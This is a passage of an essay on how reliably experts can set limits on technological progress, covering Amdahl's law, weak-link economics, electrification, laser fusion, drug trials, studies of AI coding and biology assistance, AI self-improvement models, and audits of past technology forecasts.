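Ingenuity is least likely to break a ceiling that has been proved. Nobody has beaten Shannon's bound, or printed evenly spaced lines in one exposure with k₁ below 0.25. Dublin's limit on life expectancy had no comparable proof behind it. Yet the modem ceiling failed in practice within a year for people downloading files, while later limits on life expectancy often lasted longer. A proof covers only the situation it describes. Shannon's concerned a channel with a certain bandwidth and noise level, and the telephone companies were able to supply a different channel.

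For planners, whether the assumptions still apply and who could change them therefore matter more. Raising clock speeds would require a different kind of switch or a practical way to remove much more heat, and twenty years of well-funded work have produced neither at a price that desktop computer makers would pay. The lithography forecasts depended on lenses and factory methods that many companies were paid to improve. Like the supposed 30-kelvin limit on superconductors, these were limits of particular methods, and a better-informed reader could have asked which other methods were available.

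The distance from the bound also matters, and people can often calculate it even when they don't know how to cover it. In 1984, a 2,400-bit modem used about 7% of the line's capacity, so Shannon's theorem was no reason to expect progress to stop. It became a very good reason once modems used 93%. The experts of 1977 could have made the same check. They assumed an NA of 0.167, which was a sixth of the maximum in air, and a k₁ of 1, which was four times the floor. The laws of optics therefore allowed features 24 times smaller at the same wavelength, yet the experts predicted that only a change in wavelength would allow further progress. Demographers can't make this calculation, because nobody knows how long people would live if medicine did everything that biology allows.

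## Constraints that fast progress elsewhere leaves in place

When clock speeds stalled and chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip, programmers ran into a limit that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl had described in 1967. Four processors rarely run a program four times as fast, because some steps have to wait for the results of others, and extra processors can't shorten the wait. The same limit applies to any project in which only one part speeds up. People who doubt that a breakthrough will change much soon are usually relying on this limit.

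### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of the work runs ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the other 20% would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

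After the tenfold speed-up, the unchanged fifth of the work takes up 71% of the remaining time. Making the fast part another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8, while halving the time the slow part takes would instead raise it to 5.6. As the rest of a process gets faster, improving the bottleneck saves a larger share of the remaining time, so money and talent tend to move there.

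People also change what they do with a faster tool. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories reported programs that ran more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors, although 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to be done in sequence. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's law would have capped the speedup at 250 times or less. Gustafson's team had used the extra power to solve bigger problems, and the sequential part hardly grew as the problems did. Amdahl's law still limits how much sooner the old job can finish, but people may now want to do a different job.

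### An economy's weakest inputs

Economists have a similar idea about production in general. Michael Kremer called his 1993 version the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Charles Jones of Stanford calls inputs like that seal "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do the calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

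How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Amdahl's law corresponds exactly to an elasticity of 0.5. The table applies the standard formula to the earlier example, with the improving input making up 80% of costs at the start.

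| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if that input improves tenfold | Gain if it improves without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0 (only the weakest input counts) | None | None |

Small differences in this number produce very different forecasts of economic growth. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. Most of the gain from automating a task therefore comes later, as the machine keeps improving. With a gap of 3 points, the machine's productivity relative to a worker's takes about 23 years to double. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the draft for forecasts of 4% more output by 2040 and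 a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

Jones accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In his fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that companies will automate the slow tasks earlier than Jones allows for. Past data can't settle that disagreement, since it concerns tasks that nobody has automated yet.

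### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of a weak link. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Electrification had no large effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when just over half of that power was electric.

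In a steam-age factory, one big engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into a cheaper single-storey building. But this required a new factory, and an owner with a sound old one had little reason to abandon it. David calculated that the spread of these separate motors could explain about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

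A forecaster in 1900 could have believed every claim about what electric motors could do and still correctly predicted that they would not transform factory productivity within five years. The same prediction would have been right in 1905 and 1910. By 1920 it would soon have proved wrong, although motors had not suddenly improved.

Electrification is a hand-picked case that sceptics favour, just as the other side favours Rutherford's speech. David wrote partly to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and American productivity growth picked up about five years later. The delay also depends on what people have to rebuild. AI software reaches its users through computers and internet connections they already have, so forty years is probably a poor guide to the delay for AI.

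### Laser fusion

In a laser-fusion experiment, lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse and release energy. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target that released 3.15 megajoules. The laser needed about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, so the fusion energy came to about 1% of the electricity used. Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* describes the facility as giving back more energy than it takes in, which is true only of the target.

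The targets have improved quickly since then. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that on 7 April 2025 a target released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. It credits a better-made target and better delivery of the light. The previous record was 5.2 megajoules, and the laboratory still listed 8.6 as the record in March 2026. The gain had nearly tripled in under two and a half years, but if the laser drew as much energy as before, the fusion energy was still less than 3% of what the laser drew.

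A fusion power station can power its own laser only if three numbers multiply to at least 1: the share of electricity that the laser turns into light, the gain of the target, and the share of the fusion heat that a generator turns back into electricity. The laser here turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light, and a generator typically converts 40% of the heat, so the target would need a gain of about 360. With a 15% efficient laser, a gain of 17 would be enough. Designers of fusion power stations plan to use newer lasers of roughly that efficiency, though nobody has built one as large as this facility's. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, while this facility fires at most a few times a day.

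The engineers who designed the facility in the 1990s wanted to study nuclear weapons and didn't need an efficient laser. Its electricity use is therefore much better evidence for a limit on this machine, which will never generate power, than for a limit on laser fusion in general.

Success has also exposed a new constraint. In February 2026 the facility's director told users that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). Engineers are working on the laser as well as the targets. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA and LLNL Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile Mission* describes an approved upgrade that would raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules per shot but would not make it more efficient.

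### Protein structures and drug trials

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Laboratories worked out some 190,000 of these shapes over about fifty years, and a single one often took months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino acid sequences in a blind competition. Its median score was 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

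A company that wants to turn such knowledge into a medicine must still test the medicine on people. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, published these averages in 2021 for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety, in a small group | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit | 29% | 3.6 years |
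| Phase 3: a large comparison | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.3 years |
| From first trial to approval | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

Other methods give somewhat different rates. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated in 2019 that 13.8% of drug programmes get from the first trial to approval.

Finding a molecule and testing it in cells and animals takes roughly five of the 15.5 or so years needed to develop a drug. If software made that stage instantaneous, development would still take about 10.5 years, which by Amdahl's law is a speedup of about 1.5 times. Most drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, often because acting on the chosen protein does too little for the disease. Knowing the protein's structure more accurately can help chemists design a molecule that fits it, but it can't help them determine whether they picked the right protein.

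Better molecules could still improve the odds of approval. A 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, and 4 of 10 passed phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of such drugs would win approval, more than twice the trade group's average. But ten drugs are far too few to establish the phase 2 rate, and a drug that is more likely to succeed still has to go through the trials.

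Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that clinical trials could get shorter. He thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a drug works twice as well, its trial needs about a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them takes less time. But a trial still has to follow patients for two years to detect a side effect that takes two years to appear.

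The Covid-19 vaccines are his example of what is possible. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for production before the results were in, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. A firm prediction that a vaccine would take at least five years would have been wrong. Yet even in an emergency with almost unlimited money, testing and production took about eleven months once the design was settled.

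Long trials delay each drug, but they don't limit how many drugs can be in trials at once. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough patients and money to test them, approvals could eventually rise tenfold even if each trial took as long as it does now. Trial length is therefore a much better reason to set a limit on how soon the first results will arrive than on how many will follow.

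### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers don't have to wait for patients, and AI tools for programming have improved especially fast. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

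The effect shrank at every step towards a finished product. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but made only 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of changes. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. If Amdahl's law applied directly and commits measured the speed of coding, writing code would account for about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases to no more than about 1.6 times their original number.

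Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, such as reviewing the code. Their model assumes that human bottlenecks are the reason releases grow less than code output. But developers may also be putting more into each release, or using AI for experiments they never meant to publish, and either could produce the same pattern.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people need time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which. Their data are observational, contain no direct measure of quality, and leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

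An earlier estimate is even smaller. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

One company doubled its output by changing how it handled the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed (proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times, but this took ten months. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output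 by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as people kept using it.

Reviewers could not keep up as pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by only half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company then gave much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%.

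Here the company routed work around a bottleneck within months, which someone relying on Amdahl's law might not have expected. It is less clear whether this lowered the quality of the code. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also did not assign the tools at random, and when He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, their main estimate of the gain fell to 1.46 times. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, and in its older code the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant. Pull request counts also don't measure the value of the added code.

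### Novices in a laboratory

Language models outscore experts on some written tests of virology, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge carries over to laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks modelled on producing a virus, using harmless materials. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

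The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the work, such as keeping cells free of contamination, is learned by watching. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing.

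The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a substantial effect. A trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with the models got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely as one without it to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

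The trial also shows little about trained biologists or people skilled at using AI. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Most importantly, the participants had mid-2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held novices back. The result is a good reason to doubt that high test scores made mid-2025 models powerful laboratory assistants for beginners, but it gives no basis for setting a limit on what later models can do.

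A capability may also do harm without being widely adopted. Electric motors had to spread through thousands of factories before they affected national productivity, but a single group could release a virus or attack a bank. Jones writes that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking one link can be enough to damage a whole chain. Attackers also have to complete a chain of tasks, as the novices found, so bottlenecks sometimes protect people. But anyone who sets a safety limit has to identify the attacker's bottlenecks, and slow adoption by ordinary companies reveals little about them.

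### Two readings of the same bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, useful products and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. They expect bottlenecks to limit the pace, so that large economic effects take decades, as with electricity. A model's sudden improvement on a test doesn't speed up adoption, because companies must still reorganize their work. In medicine or driving, they must also collect evidence that a system is safe, which means using it cautiously at first.

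Amodei accepts most of the same constraints. He lists the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. But he expects very capable AI to find ways around many of them over time, through better experiments, simulations or cheaper equipment. So he predicts that, once such AI exists, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in people believing this.

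Amodei predicts that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. By Amdahl's law, that requires speeding up at least 90% of the work, measured by time, even if AI does that part instantly. If clinical trials and animal studies take up more than 10% of the time and can't be shortened, the same projects can't finish ten times sooner. Amodei would answer that AI will change which projects biologists choose, much as Gustafson's team chose bigger problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would first want to see one of these slow stages get shorter.

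For the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on processes that involve patients, construction or regulators. Their case is weaker where a company can change its own rules, as one did with code review in He and colleagues' study.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

AI research is mostly software work, so it might escape many of these constraints. If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement could speed up the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

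Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Suppose a model that scores one point higher makes research more productive, and the added research leads to more efficient algorithms, which raise the index further. They estimate that algorithms become about 1% more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort, and that this efficiency affects capability as strongly as extra computing power does. If so, a productivity gain of about 15% per point is enough for each point to produce one more. Progress accelerates by itself if the gain is larger, and each round adds less than the one before if it is smaller.

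Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of roughly 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. That is below the 15% threshold, even using a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

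The feedback could more than double progress even if it stays below the threshold for sustaining itself. At 9%, each point of progress leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to about 0.32 more, and so on, so every point that comes from outside yields 2.3 in total.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again. They also expect the gain per point to have been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. Their finding that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself is a reasonable best guess, but not a safe basis for a firm limit.

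This model also has bottlenecks. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest went on experiments. Faster thinking doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a process with two steps whose computing costs add up, where AI can improve only one step. If the steps start out equally expensive, making one ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that step alone can more than double the efficiency of the whole, as in Amdahl's formula. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI starts to help with the other step.

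A forecaster could easily misread such a spurt, or miss the start of a longer one. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast even when the feedback is not self-sustaining. Organizations also learn from each other's improvements, so the industry as a whole can cross the threshold for self-sustaining feedback while each company's own research is still below it.

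## Audits of past technology forecasts

If sudden leaps usually surprise experts, most old forecasts should have predicted that new technologies would arrive later than they did. Researchers can check this with an audit, in which they score every forecast on a list written years ago. Because the list predates the outcomes, an audit avoids the worst of the selection effect in collections of famous mistakes. A forecast is pessimistic if the event came sooner than predicted, and optimistic if it came later or never.

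### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains the scoring. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, a 3 ("Not Yet") one that still might, and a 4 or 5 one that was plainly wrong. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

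The panel's highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence ranked near the bottom. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

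The pass mark was stricter than it looks. A forecast that seven judges rated "Okay" and one rated "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed. But a forecast could pass with an average of exactly 2 if four judges rated it "Bingo" and the other four rated it "Not Yet", because the scale mixes up whether a prediction came true with how remarkable the judges found it.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their main list of 100 innovations. Some of the items are so radical that Muehlhauser questioned whether they meant this, but he concluded that they did. They also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%, so they must have considered the main hundred likelier than that. These two prominent forecasters therefore expected roughly twice as many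 of the innovations as arrived. They overestimated progress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument from leaps were right.

However, this audit could hardly have detected pessimism. All the forecasts had the same deadline, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999. Innovations that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee didn't count at all.

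An older audit also found large differences between fields. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, in 1976 George Wise gathered many forecasts that he could judge right or wrong and sorted them into 18 areas of technology. The share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area.

### Sooner or later than predicted

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues analysed some 300 forecasts and found that they were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Only two of the nine forecast features they tested, method and time range, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range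 ones.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a similar method to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from technology to population and the economy. Her team extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*. Researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, a senior analyst checked their work, and they verified 435 forecasts. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, it counted as correct if it missed by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1967 for 2000 was correct if it happened between 1990 and 2010.

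Mullins also found that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. Forecasts based on trends again beat expert opinion. Among these long-range forecasts, though, the length of time being forecast made no clear difference to accuracy.

An even split means that experts have no general tendency to predict dates that are too late. It also means that an expert's best guess makes a poor limit. If half of the events that happened came sooner than predicted, someone who hears "about 2035" and plans on "not before 2035" will be wrong about half the time.

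The even split probably understates how optimistic the forecasts were, too. Mullins measures the error in a date from the year when the event occurred, so a forecast that has never come true has no date error. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 30 events came earlier than forecast, 30 came later and 40 still haven't happened after their dates have passed. The errors would be evenly balanced among the 60 events that occurred, even though 70 of the 100 forecasts were optimistic.

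Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. If an expert says that something will happen, but not for fifteen years, the claim that it will happen therefore deserves more trust than the fifteen-year limit.

### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable audit, *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), covers predictions that various authors made in the 1990s about the weapons and military equipment of 2020. Kott and Perconti had ten experienced military technologists judge the predictions, and found an average accuracy of 0.76. One prediction was that some tank munitions would be laser-guided, and another was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

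Forecasts about information technology again did best. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) reports an average accuracy of 87% for technologies such as sensing, electronic warfare and command systems, compared with 65% for physical ones such as vehicles, guns and armour. The judges also used a looser standard, which accepted a forecast that hadn't come true if it pointed in a promising direction and engineers had made significant progress. By that standard, 89% of the forecasts were good. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) therefore gives the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

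An optimistic forecast can hardly fail the looser standard. Even the stricter figure depends on modest wording, since one type of laser-guided munition is enough to make "some" true. Kott and Perconti held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and argue that such forecasts should guide research spending, so they have a professional interest in finding them accurate. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can say anything useful about technology twenty years ahead.

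Kott also disputes that leaps make technology unpredictable. He calculated the firepower of weapons used between 1300 and 2015, from archers to tanks, as the energy a weapon could direct at a target in a given time, relative to its own weight. Firepower doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. New kinds of weapon took over as old ones stopped improving, and he argues that firepower would have levelled off without them. A leap to a new technology can therefore be part of a predictable trend. However, somebody who extended the old trend from 1830 would have expected firepower to double by 1890, but at the new rate it grew sixteenfold.

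### Futurists and their judges

Futurists, who make broad predictions about the world decades ahead, have received very different marks. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes an audit he commissioned from the research group Arb. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right, so he chose three science-fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb excluded their fiction and collected about a third of their other writing, and contractors helped mark each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

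The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The last column shows the score with all ambiguous predictions counted as wrong, then with all counted as right.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Score without ambiguous cases | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35–56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40–54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28–39% |

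Karnofsky considers Asimov's record quite impressive because many of his correct predictions were far from obvious. He considers Heinlein's record bad. Arb could settle 17 of Heinlein's difficult predictions, and one was right. Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to Kahn and Wiener. He thinks people often get 40 to 50% of interesting predictions right, and look foolish only because they announced them with great confidence.

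The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, giving the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, notes that Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and Arb, and that he treats the poor record as evidence against today's long-range forecasting by people who want to help future generations. Luu's and Karnofsky's verdicts each suited their wider arguments, as Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and was answering critics who doubted that anyone could foresee such things.

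The audits mostly scored different people, but Kurzweil's record shows how much a score depends on the judge. One often-repeated claim is that 127 of his 147 predictions, or 86%, were correct or nearly correct. Luu got 7% by checking a Wikipedia list that one article cited in support of that claim. Karnofsky cites separate assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Those about 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false, while for 2019 the false ones were nearly three times as common. Kurzweil's mistakes were mostly optimistic. In 2001, for example, he expected that within ten years human life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

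Judges can disagree about whether a vaguely worded forecast came true. In 1964 Clarke predicted that, perhaps within fifty years, people would be able to conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this correct, and Karnofsky assumes that Clarke meant something like a business call. A stricter judge could read it as a claim that working remotely has no disadvantages, and mark it wrong. Arb also later lowered the prediction's difficulty rating, which Karnofsky thinks was a mistake.

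Neither audit provides much evidence on whether futurists' predicted dates are too late. Most of the predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average interval from the same author's dated predictions. That may be adequate for counting correct predictions, but it can't show by how many years a writer was wrong.

### Why the evidence is thin

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, hoped that old forecasts would show how far ahead people can usefully predict. He searched for audits and commissioned Mullins's study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of these studies, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti.

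Imprecise wording is one difficulty, and it can even reverse the direction of an error. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that its accuracy depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast was about right if it meant thousands, but far too optimistic if it meant billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

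Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. A score of 45% or 76% means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a perfect score by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Auditors could compare the experts with a simple rule, or with a poll of educated people taken at the time, but such comparisons are rare. Fye and Mullins did compare the forecasts they audited with random guesses, but Muehlhauser finds their method unconvincing.

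Forecasters may not have tried very hard either, because few of them expected anyone to check. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for organizations that publish lists of promising research topics and later report how those lists turned out. He found no company or public programme that does. (His own firm is developing a tool to detect such topics, so he has a reason to stress the gap.)

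Muehlhauser considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgement better designed. Tetlock gave experts a complete set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. The experts' accuracy fell over periods of about three to five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Those periods are useful for setting near-term limits, but Tetlock's questions were mainly about politics and economics.

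### Asking AI models about scientific advances

A recent audit found that forecasts consistently predicted advances later than they happened, but the forecasts came from AI models, not people. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They took advances in the natural sciences from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and advances in AI from lists of popular papers and records of test scores. Six models answered questions about whether an advance would happen, what method would achieve it and when. The main results cover events after the end of each model's training data.

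Wu and colleagues based the "whether" questions on real findings, for which the right answer was yes, and altered versions, for which it was no. One real finding was that certain drugs strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. The altered version said the drugs would not strengthen or prolong the pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. No model scored above 52.6% on these questions, while answering no every time would have scored 57%. But GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time.

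The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The average error ranged from about five months for LLaMA 3.3 to three years for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 predicted the morphine result for November 2029, almost four years after it was published.

These errors could come partly from the choice of events. If a hundred possible discoveries were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a sensible forecaster would date every one five years ahead, and would be too late on about half and too early on the rest. An auditor who collected the published discoveries after two years would find about twenty, and the forecaster would have been at least three years too late on all of them. The audit would leave out the other eighty because they hadn't been published yet.

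The same thing could have happened with the timing questions, because every advance in them had been published by March 2026. The models' predictions could be decades too late but not much too early. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they selected events. They also report that always predicting the average publication date would have beaten every model. But that rule requires knowing when the events took place, information the models did not have.

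One example avoids this problem because nobody knew the answer beforehand. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted, but a single case can't establish a general bias.

The near-chance scores on whether an advance would happen are hard to interpret too. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on events after its cutoff and about 50% on events before it, some of which it may have read about in training. Poor foresight can't explain the score on the earlier events. The questions may partly test whether a model can tell a very specific finding from a slightly altered copy. Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But they took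 part after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognized, and acknowledge that some familiarity may have remained.

### Few people have scored the word "no"

Most of these audits score predictions that something would happen, whereas the argument from leaps is about predictions that something would not. Kahn and Wiener's failed prediction of human hibernation by 2000 shows that they were too hopeful about it, but doesn't show how often they were right to rule things out.

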